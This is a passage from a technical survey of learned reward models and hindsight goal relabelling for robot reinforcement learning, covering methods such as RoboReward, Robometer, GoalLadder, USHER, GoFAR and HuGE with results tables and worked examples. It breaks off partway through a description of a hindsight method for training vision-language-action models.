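Lee and colleagues then used the rewards to improve a policy on a real robot arm with an algorithm called DSRL. DSRL starts from a policy pretrained on demonstrations and learns to choose the random noise from which that policy generates its actions. It received one reward at the end of each attempt. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

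| Task | Before training | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | RoboReward 8B | Human rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy monkey on a towel | 5% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 45% | 80% | 90% |

The improvement over the starting policy is too large to be due to chance, but the gap between RoboReward and human rewards could be due to chance. The two had 10 and 15 successes on one task, and 16 and 18 on the other.

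In simulation, more accurate reward models trained better policies, with a correlation of 0.83 across three tasks. The comparison included the original VLM and versions saved at different stages of fine-tuning, so the models ranged from poor to good. The correlation supports discarding a bad reward model, but it doesn't show whether a small lead on a benchmark matters. Even a highly accurate reward model can still train a poor policy, as Tien and colleagues found with preference models.

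### Learning from pairs of attempts

Assigning progress scores to a failed attempt is difficult, since the robot may pick up a cup, drop it and pick it up again. It is much easier to say that a successful attempt was better. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, use this to learn from failures that nobody has scored. They start with a 4B VLM and train it on three predictions at once:

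- **Progress:** in a successful demonstration of $T$ frames, frame $t$ has a target of $t/T$, so the sixth of eight frames gets 0.75.
- **Success:** the last frame of a demonstration counts as a success and the earlier ones don't.
- **Preference:** given two videos and one instruction, the model predicts which video carries out the instruction better.

The third prediction uses three kinds of video pairs. Some pair a success with a failure or a less complete attempt at the same task. Others pair videos of different tasks, and the one that fits the instruction is preferred. The rest pair a demonstration with a version that plays partly in reverse, as if the robot had undone its work. All videos are sampled to eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue. When it scores a single attempt, it sees only the current and earlier frames, so it can supply a reward at every step.

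Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on a million recordings from 21 types of robot and tested it on 976 new recordings from three institutions. They used Kendall's $\tau_a$ to measure how well it ranks attempts. This is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. If there are no ties, a score of 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the right order.

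| Training | Value-order correlation | Ranking of attempts ($\tau_a$) |
|---|---|---|
| Progress and success only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With preferences, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With preferences and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Value-order correlation hardly changes while the ranking score doubles, which confirms that success videos alone are a poor test of a reward. RoboReward 4B scored 0.50 on the ranking, and generative value learning with GPT-5 mini scored 0.19. A version of Robometer trained only on RoboReward's data reached 0.55, so most of the full Robometer's lead over RoboReward seems to come from its larger dataset.

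On a real robot arm, DSRL with Robometer's rewards raised success on a one-stage task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% with RoboReward's. On a two-stage task, success was 70% with Robometer and 20% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the evidence for a difference is much stronger on the two-stage task.

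### Progress score or success detector?

Lee and colleagues chose a five-point scale based on an experiment in simulation. They fine-tuned the same VLM to predict either success or progress, and used each version to train policies on three tasks. Progress scores, whether continuous or in five steps, worked nearly as well as the simulator's own yes-or-no reward, but the learned yes-or-no reward worked much worse. The simulator's reward gave no partial credit either, so the difference must come from errors in the learned one. One plausible reason is that those errors always turn a success into a failure or the reverse, while a progress model can be only slightly wrong, such as by giving a 4 instead of a 5.

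Liu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that VLMs are better suited to answering questions than to predicting precise numbers, and that progress models perform poorly when a policy learns from scratch. Their method, VLMeg, leaves GPT-5.5 unchanged and uses it as a success detector:

1. A video generator, adapted with three to five demonstrations, starts from the first camera image and produces a video of the task being completed.
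2. A small encoder compares every frame of the robot's attempt with the last part of this video. If no frame reaches a similarity of 0.95, the attempt counts as a failure and the VLM is not consulted.
3. Otherwise, the VLM receives the most similar frame, the first image and the final generated frame, and answers 1 or 0.
4. Every step of the attempt earns ten times this answer, plus a reward for following the generated video.

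VLMeg beat five reward baselines, including RoboReward and Robometer, on all 12 tasks in the simulator MetaWorld. It also beat RoboReward on three real-world tasks, where people intervened during training.

The two studies differ in nearly every respect that could matter.

| | Lee and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Pretrained on demonstrations | Untrained in simulation |
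| Success detector | Small VLM fine-tuned on the same tasks | GPT-5.5, shown images before and after success |
| Progress model | The same small VLM, fine-tuned on the same tasks | Released models, one of them also adapted to the task |
| Extra reward for exploration | None | Only with the success detector |

The last row is the most important. VLMeg's fourth step gives partial credit at every timestep, so the comparison is not between a pure success detector and progress scores. When Liu and colleagues removed the partial credit, the policy succeeded too rarely to learn efficiently from success alone. When they removed the VLM instead, the policy could earn a high reward by copying the arm's movements without moving the object. These results are good evidence for combining the VLM's reward with partial credit.

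Learned progress scores can work even when a policy starts from scratch. Liang and colleagues trained a version of Robometer on simulated successes and failures. On two new tasks in the same simulator, policies that started from scratch learned two to four times as efficiently with this model's reward as with the true yes-or-no reward. *Rewarding DINO* also reports training policies from scratch with its learned reward, in a version of MetaWorld. The reward model's training data include both random and expert behaviour, because a reward learned only from demonstrations is undefined in the states an untrained policy visits.

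The reward model's familiarity with the images may matter more than the type of reward. RoboReward was trained on real-robot videos, and Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) found in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* that it produced no meaningful success in MetaWorld, even though their policies had demonstrations to start from. A progress score seems the better choice when the reward model has been trained on similar scenes, including failures. Otherwise, a strong general VLM with reference images is probably safer, but the agent then needs some other incentive to get near the goal.

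### The same goal in different words

A sentence is a convenient way to state a goal, but the same goal can be worded in many ways. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, measured how much the wording affects the reward. They took 2,390 cases from Lee and colleagues' benchmark and wrote about nine paraphrases for each, 21,673 in total. They had three language models check every paraphrase and discarded any that at least one model rejected. In one case, "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and "After picking radish, place in pink bowl" received scores of 1 and 5 for the same video.

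The table shows how often the same model gave a video both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5).

| Model | Synonyms | New sentence structure | Action restated as result, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3% | 56.3% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3% | 20.4% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 20.3% | 22.8% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 15.3% | 19.2% | 25.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 14.4% | 16.4% |
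| RoboReward 8B | 3.4% | 10.2% | 11.4% |
| RoboReward 4B | 3.4% | 7.2% | 8.6% |

A single unusual paraphrase is enough to count as a contradiction. Individual paraphrases reversed the verdict on the original instruction less often, in 4 to 10% of cases for GPT-5.1. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent, as the two Qwen models show. Training on robot rewards apparently improved consistency, though the videos come from the same sources as RoboReward's training data, which favours it. When Jeung and colleagues used the scores to pick the best of several recorded attempts, the more consistent models picked better attempts, even among models with similar average errors. The problem could be worse in hindsight relabelling if a VLM also writes the new instructions, because the wording would then vary between rollouts.

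Gumbsch and colleagues make use of this sensitivity. Their method, Demo2Reward, searches for the wording that makes a frozen VLM judge most accurately. It needs a few demonstrations, usually three, with a label for each step that shows whether the task is complete. The program cuts each demonstration off at every possible point, which gives many examples of unfinished attempts. A second VLM sees the current instruction and some of the mistakes it caused, and proposes a new one. The program keeps the new instruction if it improves

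$$\text{TNR} + 0.01\,\text{TPR}$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished attempts judged unfinished and TPR is the share of successes judged successful.

On a can-moving task, the VLM given the original instruction accepted every success but also 26.1% of the unfinished attempts, for a score of 0.739 + 0.01 = 0.749. With the best new instruction, it accepted 68.8% of the successes and no unfinished attempts, for a score of 1.007. An instruction that made the VLM always answer "no" would score 1.000, so the search can easily get stuck there. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore run the search ten times and keep the best result. Some of the winning instructions are wrong. One describes a blue stick as red, apparently because it looks red to the VLM when the gripper is next to it.

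These error rates are probably optimistic because they come from the same demonstrations that guided the search. The policies' success rates provide independent evidence. In MetaWorld, the new instructions raised success by up to 40% compared with the original wording. On a real robot putting a lid on a pot, success was 20% higher after about 100 attempts, and matched training with a hand-written success check. But the wording is tuned to one task and camera view, and a relabelled goal would need its own demonstrations and search.

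### Letting the model choose a goal image

In GoalLadder, Zakharov and Whiteson use the VLM only to compare two images and pick the one closer to the goal in the instruction, not to score the robot's behaviour directly. The best image found so far becomes the agent's goal, and the reward is based on the latent distance to that image, as in RIG.

At regular intervals the VLM compares five random frames from the latest attempt with the current best image. Any frame that wins joins a pool of at most ten candidates, which then compete in pairs. Their ratings follow the Elo system used in chess. If candidates $i$ and $j$ have ratings $e_i$ and $e_j$, the expected result for $i$ is

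$$E_i = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(e_j - e_i)/C}}$$

where $C$ sets the scale. A candidate that leads by $C$ points has an expected result of 0.91, so a win barely changes its rating and a loss lowers it a lot. Because a rating builds up over many comparisons, one wrong answer from the VLM rarely decides the goal. Every 5,000 steps the algorithm adopts the top-rated image and recomputes the rewards of all stored transitions for it. The VLM plays no part in that relabelling, so it costs no extra queries.

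GoalLadder, using Gemini 2.0 Flash as the VLM, averaged about 95% success on the seven control tasks. A method that trained a reward model on the same VLM's comparisons, with the same number of queries, averaged about 45%. On the robot tasks, GoalLadder needed about 4,500 queries. An earlier preference method needed about 15,000 comparisons for similar results, even though its comparisons were labeled using the true reward and contained no mistakes.

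GoalLadder works only for goals that a single image can show, and Zakharov and Whiteson acknowledge that visual similarity may be a poor measure of progress in some settings.

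## What happens when relabelled experience is scored by a learned reward?

Hindsight replay gives every relabelled transition a correct reward when the reward function is programmed, but a learned reward function can score some transitions wrongly. How much harm these errors can do depends first on where the hindsight goals come from.

### Certain labels and estimated ones

If the hindsight goal is an observation from the rollout itself, such as its last camera image, the robot has achieved that goal by definition. The algorithm can assign the positive reward without running the reward model, as DISCERN does for goals it copies from the last frames of an episode. In a 50-step rollout relabelled with its final image, the model then scores only the other 49 states. Most of those states don't achieve the goal, so the likely errors are false positives for states that only resemble the final one.

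Labels are just as certain for the goal sets of Vélez García and colleagues, such as "cube here, arm anywhere", because code can check whether a state belongs to the set. If the set is "all tidy tables", the learned reward has to estimate membership, so the label is no longer certain.

When goals are sentences, a recorded observation can't serve as a goal. HER needs a map from each state to a goal it satisfies, and no such map exists here. The program has to propose candidate goals and use the learned reward to determine which ones the rollout achieved, so every label, including the positive ones, comes from that reward.

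Many of these judgments also concern pairs unlike any in the model's training data. Suppose a robot has made 1,000 attempts, each at one of 100 instructions. Relabelling can produce 100,000 pairs of attempt and instruction, and the robot was following the instruction in only 1,000 of them. The rest include pairs such as a failed attempt to fold a shirt and the instruction "put the sock in the drawer". High accuracy on attempts paired with their own instructions is weak evidence of accuracy on the other 99%.

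### Choosing a goal by inverse reinforcement learning

A program that relabels rollouts with new goals needs a rule for choosing each rollout's goal. Choosing the goal with the highest reward fails even if all the rewards are correct, because most rollouts are then labelled with the easiest goal. *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues, 2020) derives a better rule from inverse reinforcement learning, which uses an agent's behaviour to infer what reward it was pursuing.

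They start from an ideal collection of goals and rollouts. Goals occur in it with a chosen probability $p(g)$, and among the rollouts that the environment allows, those with higher return for their goal are exponentially more common. If the goals stay fixed and the policy changes to approach this ideal, the result is a standard form of reinforcement learning that also rewards varied behaviour. If the recorded rollouts stay fixed and the goals change, the best choice of goal for a rollout $\tau$ follows the distribution

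$$q(g \mid \tau) \propto p(g)\,\exp\Big(\sum_t r_g(s_t,a_t) - \log Z(g)\Big)$$

The normalising term $Z(g)$ sums $e^{\text{return}}$ over all possible rollouts, weighted by the environment's probabilities. It is large when many rollouts score well on the goal, so subtracting its logarithm from a return shows how that return compares with what is usual for the goal. The full sum is impossible to compute for a real task, but averaging $e^{\text{return}}$ over a batch of stored rollouts gives an estimate.

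The table shows an example batch of two rollouts and two equally common goals. Both rollouts earn more on the easy goal, so the highest-reward rule would never pick the hard one. With the normalising term, the second rollout gets the hard goal 78% of the time, because its return of 4 is high for that goal.

| Rollout | Return, easy goal | Return, hard goal | Probability of choosing the hard goal | The same, if the model scores rollout 1 as 6 on the hard goal |
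|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 6% | 55% |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 78% | 31% |

Ordinary hindsight replay is a special case. If the reward is minus infinity for ending anywhere but the goal and 0 otherwise, the formula puts all the probability on the state where the rollout ended. The general version also covers goals that aren't states, such as a weighting of speed against energy use.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that relabelling in this way never moves the data further from the ideal collection. In their experiments on six goal-reaching tasks, the method learned at least as fast as the other relabelling methods they tried. On very sparse-reward versions of two tasks, it was the only method that made progress. Relabelling with random goals worked surprisingly well, and on some tasks it beat relabelling with the final state.

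They also discarded the task labels from 900 demonstrations of nine manipulation tasks and used inverse reinforcement learning to infer new ones. A policy trained to imitate the relabelled data did much better than one trained without labels. The normalising term mattered here too. In an experiment on running, they added a constant to one task's reward. A version of the method without the term then assigned too many demonstrations to that task, and the resulting policy performed worse, while the full method was unaffected.

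*Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pinto and Abbeel, 2020) reaches a similar rule by ranking. The algorithm draws candidate tasks at random, scores the new rollout and a store of recent ones on each, and picks the task on which the new rollout ranks highest. If several tasks tie, it picks the one where the return most exceeds the value function's prediction. In one test, a point had to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle. For a curved path, the algorithm chose a task with an obstacle inside the curve, where the detour made sense. Plain hindsight replay changed only the goal, not the obstacle's position.

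On five simulated tasks, this method outperformed training without relabelling and relabelling with random tasks, in some cases with only 20% of the experience. A version that skips the ranking and uses only the comparison with the value function needs less computation and often did as well.

### When the error chooses the goal

Both papers use known reward functions. Whether their rules stay safe with a learned reward depends on the kind of error the reward model makes. If the model scores every rollout 5 points too high on one goal, the normalising term also rises by 5 and the error cancels. An error on a single rollout doesn't cancel. In the last column of the table, the model wrongly gives the first rollout a return of 6 on the hard goal. That rollout now gets the hard goal 55% of the time, while the second rollout, which really is good, gets it only 31% of the time because the false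 score raises that goal's normalising term.

Ranking has the same weakness, especially on goals that no rollout has achieved. With a yes-or-no reward, all the failed rollouts should tie at zero, but a single false positive outweighs the value function's prediction and puts that rollout first.

The risk grows with the number of candidates. Suppose a rollout has achieved none of 20 candidate goals and a success detector has a false-positive rate of 5% on each, with independent errors. The chance that at least one goal looks achieved is

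$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

If a detector has a 5% false-positive rate per goal and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive among 100 candidate goals is 99.4%. Keeping that chance at 5% with only 20 candidates would require a false-positive rate of about 0.26% per goal. Requiring a second detector to agree would lower the rate to 0.25% if its errors were equally rare and independent of the first detector's. But two models trained on similar images probably share many of their errors.

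Now suppose that one rollout in ten achieves exactly one of the 20 goals, and the detector never misses a success. If the program picks at random among the goals that look achieved, it relabels about 68 of every 100 rollouts, and about 61 of those labels are wrong. If it instead picked one of the 20 goals at random for each rollout, without using the scores, it would produce only about five false positives per 100 rollouts. Only one rollout in 200 would be a genuine success, but the remaining rewards would be correct zeros, which show the learner that most attempts fail. Picking only among goals that look achieved removes those zeros.

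The 64% figure assumes that errors are independent, which is pessimistic. If the same odd camera angle makes the detector wrong about many goals at once, fewer rollouts contain an error, although each of them contains several. A graded score also has this problem. If 20 goals are equally far from being achieved and their scores have independent normal errors, the highest score is on average 1.9 standard deviations too high.

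Learned scores can still be useful for choosing a goal if something else supplies the reward. The single-transition version of Eysenbach and colleagues' method chooses goals with a learned Q-function, which is often wrong early in training. The true reward function then scores the transition for the chosen goal, so a bad choice wastes an update but doesn't teach the agent that it succeeded. If a learned reward does both, the same error that leads to a bad choice of goal also makes the reward for that goal wrong.

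### Old rewards and self-made labels

A learned reward often changes during training, as in VICE or when people keep comparing new clips. The algorithm by Li and colleagues computes each relabelled reward when the rollout ends and stores it in the replay buffer. This is harmless if the reward function is fixed, but the stored rewards become outdated when the reward model changes.

Suppose an early reward model gives 1 whenever the gripper hides the cup from the camera, and a later model correctly gives 0. If half the stored transitions into these views still have the old reward, the Q-function learns an average reward of 0.5 for them, so the policy is still rewarded for hiding the cup.

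The alternative is to compute the reward each time training draws the transition from the buffer. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) does this for rewards made of several measured parts, such as task progress and control effort. The buffer stores the parts, and each training update combines them with weights drawn at random, regardless of how well the transition scores. Across 23 simulated control tasks, agents trained this way did about 10% better on their original task. Nauman and colleagues also found that the agent needs the weights as an input, since removing them made performance much worse.

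Relabelling with a reward model that uses images requires storing the images in the buffer and running the model again. With a million transitions and five goals for each, rescoring everything takes five million evaluations. At 0.26 seconds per judgment, the speed of the fine-tuned VLM described earlier, that would take 15 days on one processor. Scoring only the transitions that training samples takes less computation, but training samples many of them more than once. It was practical for GoalLadder to rescore its whole buffer because its reward is a distance between stored latents.

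Correcting the rewards doesn't immediately correct the Q-function, which was trained on the old ones. Each full round of exact updates is only guaranteed to multiply the largest error by the discount factor $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, halving the error can take 69 rounds. Policies that imitate relabelled rollouts have no reward to recompute. For them, the mistake is in the goal label itself, so the program has to choose the goal again.

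Neither Li and colleagues nor Nauman and colleagues measure what stale rewards cost, since their reward functions never change.

A feedback loop can form if the program also uses the relabelled rollouts to train the reward model. For example, suppose the gripper hides the cup in three training images, and two of them are wrongly labelled as successes. A classifier that fits these labels gives such images a success probability of 0.67. If the program adds every image that scores above 0.5 as a new success, then after 97 more such images, 99 out of 100 are labelled as successes and the classifier's probability rises to about 0.99, even though no person has looked at any of the new images. The policy is also rewarded for producing these images, so it produces more of them.

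Methods from earlier sections interrupt this loop by taking their positive examples from outside it. AGILE uses a fixed dataset, and VICE-RAQ adds a high-scoring state to the successes only if a person confirms it. Imitation of relabelled rollouts is less protected from false labels because it ignores failures, which could otherwise counteract them. Zhang and colleagues set out to fix this weakness.

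### A bias that remains with a perfect reward

Hindsight data can favour the wrong action even when every reward is correct. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, which ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. Action A reaches the goal immediately half the time and otherwise leaves the agent permanently stuck in a ditch. Action B always reaches the goal but takes one step longer. The true values are 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B.

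Relabelling takes its goals from the states that each rollout reached. If A works, the hindsight goal is the intended goal, but if A fails, the hindsight goal is "in the ditch", so the rollout never counts as a failure to reach the intended goal. Every hindsight example of A for the intended goal is therefore a success. The learner values A at 1 and B at 0.9, so it chooses A, which fails half the time. *USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) calls this survivorship bias.

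HER also replays each transition with its commanded goal, which restores some of the failures. Suppose the agent tried A 100 times with this goal as its command and succeeded 50 times. With four hindsight goals per transition, relabelling adds 200 successes to those 50, so the estimate for A is 250/300, or 0.83, and the agent correctly prefers B. With eight, the estimate is 450/500, or 0.9, which ties with B. If the agent had been pursuing other goals in many of those attempts, fewer failures would be replayed with this goal, and the agent would prefer A. Relabelling with the best-scoring sentence can cause the same bias, because it also assigns A's failures to other goals.

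*Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) proves that hindsight replay has no such bias in a deterministic environment where the agent can reach every goal from every state. An action there either always leads to a given next state or never does, so omitting failures loses no information about the action's effects. The paper also constructs a counterexample with randomness by adding an action that moves the agent to a random state and freezes it there. With 100 possible states, this action reaches a given goal 1% of the time. After relabelling, it appears to reach its goal every time, and in the paper's experiment the agent learned to always choose it.

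*Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (Zhang and Stadie, 2022) explains HER as a form of imitation that works because an action is guaranteed to be the best one for reaching the next state. This theory has the same limit, because the guarantee needs a deterministic world. Action A reached the goal in one step and is still the worse choice. *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Chen, 2023) studies only deterministic environments for this reason, so that it can examine a separate bias from adding up rewards over several recorded steps.

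### Reweighting the lucky outcomes

The bias has an exact size. If $s'$ is the next state, $g$ the hindsight goal and $f$ the probability (or density) of an outcome, Schramm and colleagues show that hindsight sampling changes the apparent behaviour of the environment to

$$f(s' \mid s,a,g) = \frac{f(g \mid s')}{f(g \mid s,a)}\, f(s' \mid s,a)$$

where the full version also depends on the goal the policy was pursuing and the number of steps left. For action A, the goal is certain to come up as the hindsight goal if the action works, and has probability 0.5 before anyone knows the outcome. The ratio is 1/0.5 = 2, so hindsight doubles the apparent success rate from 50% to 100%. For the ditch the ratio is 0.

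Dividing by the ratio would undo the distortion, except that no weight can restore an outcome that never appears in the data. USHER therefore mixes in a share $\alpha$ of goals drawn at random, without regard to where the rollout went, and weights each sample by

$$W = \frac{f(g \mid s,a)}{\alpha f(g \mid s,a) + (1-\alpha) f(g \mid s')}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, A succeeds 95% of the time in the mixture. A success gets a weight of 0.5/0.95 = 0.53 and a failure gets 0.5/0.05 = 10. After weighting, each outcome counts for 0.5, which restores A's true value. A second output of the Q-network learns the probabilities needed to compute the weights. Large weights such as 10 make training noisy, so USHER limits their size, which reintroduces some of the bias.

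In simulation, a car trained with HER ran a red light, while one trained with USHER waited. A robot throwing a ball in uncertain wind hit its target 75% of the time with USHER and 55% with HER. On robot-arm tasks without randomness, the two methods did equally well, though USHER needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update. A physical robot that sometimes found its short route blocked reached six of ten goals with USHER and four of ten with HER. That difference could easily be chance, but in simulation USHER succeeded nearly 100% of the time and HER about 50%.

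The proof assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. The throwing task violated this assumption because the robot couldn't observe the wind, which stayed the same throughout an episode. USHER still did better but underestimated its returns. A camera image often omits something relevant, so this limitation applies to most systems that need a learned reward.

Blier and Ollivier's method avoids hindsight goals. It raises the value of the agent's current state as a goal, and passes values back from later states only for goals drawn independently of the rollout. The method is close to C-learning and has no hindsight bias, but its updates are noisier than HER's. Schramm and colleagues found that USHER significantly outperformed a version of it on a simple reaching task.

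These corrections change which outcomes the learner sees but not how the reward scores them. If a detector mistakes the ditch for the goal, USHER gives that false positive a weight of up to 10. On average, this restores the correct share of ditch outcomes, but each still has the wrong reward.

### Learning without relabelling

GoFAR, by Ma, Yan and colleagues, in *How Far I’ll Go*, learns from a fixed dataset and doesn't relabel. It treats reaching a goal as imitating an imaginary expert who can teleport there. The reward is

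$$r(s,g) = \log \frac{p(s \mid g)}{d(s \mid g)}$$

where $p$ is the distribution of states that satisfy the goal and $d$ the distribution of states in the dataset. A classifier trained to separate the two estimates this ratio. GoFAR then trains a value function until it converges, and afterwards trains the policy to imitate recorded actions, with more weight on those that led to better results than the value function predicted. In the earlier example, A's failures stay in the data for the goal and count against it.

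The table compares the average discounted return of GoFAR with that of the best of four methods that use relabelling.

| Simulated task | GoFAR | Best method with relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a point | 27.8 | 30.0 |
| Pick up and place an object | 19.5 | 17.2 |
| Push an object | 18.9 | 16.5 |
| Slide an object | 3.67 | 2.88 |
| Bring the fingers to a pose | 11.9 | 4.84 |
| Turn a valve with three fingers | 9.34 | 2.82 |

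GoFAR achieved these results with its learned reward, while the other methods used the true yes-or-no reward. But most of the gain comes from the way GoFAR trains the policy, since it did only slightly worse with the yes-or-no reward. Adding relabelling to GoFAR made no difference, although the other methods did much worse without it.

Ma and colleagues tested the effect of randomness by adding noise to the robot's actions in the gripper task, the one task where relabelling had done best. They gave GoFAR the same yes-or-no reward as the other methods. At the lowest noise level, GoFAR was unaffected and every other method got worse. They attribute that decline to "false positive" hindsight goals that the robot reached through noise. At the highest noise level, GoFAR declined about as much as the rest. On a physical three-fingered robot, GoFAR learned from 400,000 random actions to turn a valve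 to within about 10 degrees of the target on average, while most of the other methods never learned to turn it.

A method that doesn't use relabelling still needs a correct definition of success. GoFAR's classifier learns from states that satisfy each goal, and in these experiments a known function from states to goals identified those states. Without such a function, someone would have to supply example states for each goal.

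### Feedback that only guides exploration

Another option is to keep the learned score out of the policy's training signal. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells et al., 2023) points out that a reward both defines what the agent should achieve and guides the agent there. Its method, HuGE, uses human feedback only for guidance.

People see two states that the agent has reached and say which is closer to the goal. A model $\hat d(s,g)$ learns a rough distance from these answers, much as preference learning fits a reward to comparisons of clips. To explore, the agent picks a state it has already visited, with probability

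$$p(s \mid g) \propto e^{-\alpha \hat d(s,g)}$$

The agent goes to a goal with its current policy, acts at random for a while and stores the rollout. The policy then learns, as in GCSL, by imitating rollouts relabelled with goals the agent actually reached. This step does not use the distance model.

A larger $\alpha$ makes the agent rely more on the feedback. If three visited states have estimated distances of 1, 2 and 3, but the third is actually the closest, an agent with $\alpha = 1$ still explores from the third state 9% of the time, so the error slows learning without stopping it. With $\alpha = 5$, the agent explores from that state only about one time in 22,000.

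On six simulated tasks, HuGE eventually did as well as a version that always explored from the best state, and better than a policy trained on a reward learned from comparisons. A program answered the comparisons using a simple hand-written reward. That reward worked as a guide for exploration, but a standard algorithm trained directly on it did very poorly on most tasks, so the difference came from how the reward was used rather than from its quality. In a test with noisier answers, HuGE took longer but still solved the task.

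For a simulated kitchen task, 109 people in 13 countries gave 2,678 answers through a website, most of them in sessions of a few minutes. The agent learned better from these than from the program's answers. On a physical robot that started with five demonstrations per task, people gave about 130 answers over 20 hours for pick-and-place and 150 over six hours for drawing. HuGE also needed about half as many answers as the method by Hartikainen and colleagues, in which a person picks each goal, because HuGE's model can rank states that no person has seen.

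*CueLearner* (2025) applies a similar separation to off-policy reinforcement learning. In every second episode, a model trained on a few human labels adjusts the agent's actions. The resulting transitions go into the replay buffer alongside those from the agent's own exploration, so a wrong adjustment mainly produces less useful data.

Torne and colleagues describe the policies that HuGE learns as unbiased. Human errors don't bias them, but hindsight relabelling still does, because imitating relabelled rollouts copies lucky outcomes along with reliable ones. HuGE also needs goals that are states, or close to them, because its labels are certain only in that case. If the user asked in words for folded laundry, HuGE would again need a learned reward to decide which rollouts had succeeded.

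## How does relabelling work when the goal is an instruction in words?

A rollout doesn't record which instructions it satisfied. Suppose a robot is told to put a green container in a bowl but puts a roll of tape there instead. The recording holds only camera frames and motor commands, so a model has to infer from them that the robot put the tape in the bowl.

Denamganaï, Hernandez and colleagues (2023) point out in *ETHER* that when the goal is an instruction in words, a program has to learn both functions that are given in HER, the map from states to goals (here called the relabeller) and the predicate. Training both to maximise the reward on relabelled rollouts doesn't work, because useless solutions score well. A predicate that always outputs "yes" gives a reward of 1 at every step, whatever the robot does. A relabeller that always outputs "pick up the grey box" teaches the policy only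 one instruction.

Denamganaï and colleagues address this by training two networks on a guessing game. One network describes an observation in an invented code, and the other has to find that observation among 64 others or report that it is missing. The first network then serves as the relabeller and the second as the predicate. They prove that networks that play perfectly avoid both useless solutions. But their proof also implies that such networks give every training observation its own message and reject that message for all the others. Two pictures of an agent holding the same blue ball would then need different instructions, so the predicate would be a poor test of whether the agent had reached its goal.

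The game's messages also have to resemble real instructions, and an extra training objective achieved this only partly. In a grid where an agent picks up objects, about 25% of messages named a colour in view. The agent succeeded in 67.7% of attempts, compared with 58.0% without relabelling and 74.4% with perfect labels, though standard errors of four to seven points make the ranking uncertain. In another test, a program supplied accurate but irrelevant labels, such as "wall in front, blue box on the right", whenever the agent had picked up nothing. The agent then succeeded in only 61.7% of attempts, which suggests that a true sentence helps little if it doesn't resemble anything a user would ask for.

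### Sentences from successes and descriptions

Each successful rollout correctly pairs a final state with the instruction the agent was following. *HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) trains an instruction generator on these pairs, then uses it to label the final states of failed rollouts with instructions. The agent had to fetch objects in a grid, given instructions such as "Fetch a tiny light blue ball". Without relabelling, it succeeded only about 10% of the time after five million steps. With relabelling, it did nearly as well as an agent given perfect labels, even though the generator got only about one instruction in five completely right when relabelling began.

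A partly wrong instruction can still be useful. In a separate test, Cideron and colleagues corrupted each of an instruction's four attributes (size, shade, colour and type) with a probability of 50%. Only one instruction in 16 was fully correct, but half of the attributes were right on average, and the agent performed 80% as well as with perfect labels. The agent may also tolerate errors partly because, in the published algorithm, the environment's own reward function scores the generated instruction, so a wrong one would receive no reward. As Denamganaï and colleagues point out, the method therefore learns the relabeller but still needs a correct predicate. It also can't start until the agent has succeeded at something.

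In *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) learn the predicate instead. Their agent, IMAGINE, moves around a simple two-dimensional world, where it can grasp things and make animals and plants grow. After each episode, a scripted partner lists the sentences that are true of the final scene, such as "grasp red cat". The agent treats every other sentence it knows as false and trains a reward classifier on both kinds. To relabel a transition, it uses the classifier to check 40 candidate sentences for one that fits. Checking that many raises the chance that the classifier wrongly accepts a false one.

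IMAGINE also makes up new goals by swapping words between sentences it has received. Only 45% of these are achievable; the rest include requests such as "grow red lamp". On instructions outside its training set, the reward classifier's F1 score, which falls with both false positives and false negatives, was 0.64, compared with 0.98 on familiar ones. Practising the invented goals still raised the policy's success on unfamiliar instructions from 51% to 76%. For example, the partner never mentioned growing plants, and the policy at first brought plants food as often as water, as it would for animals. The classifier correctly rewarded only water, and the policy gradually shifted towards bringing water.

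### Learning from Hindsight, step by step

A pretrained vision-language model (VLM) can describe a failure even if no one has first collected successes or descriptions. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to help train vision-language-action models (VLAs), pretrained policies that turn camera images and an instruction into robot actions.

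They build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several rollouts of the same instruction. If rollout $i$ receives reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R + \delta}$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\delta$ is a small constant. Training makes the actions in rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those in rollouts with negative advantages less likely. If every rollout fails, all the advantages are zero and the group teaches the policy nothing.

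Learning from Hindsight adds four steps:

1. **Choose groups.** The program selects groups with a mean reward below 0.8. In a group of eight, that means at most six successes.
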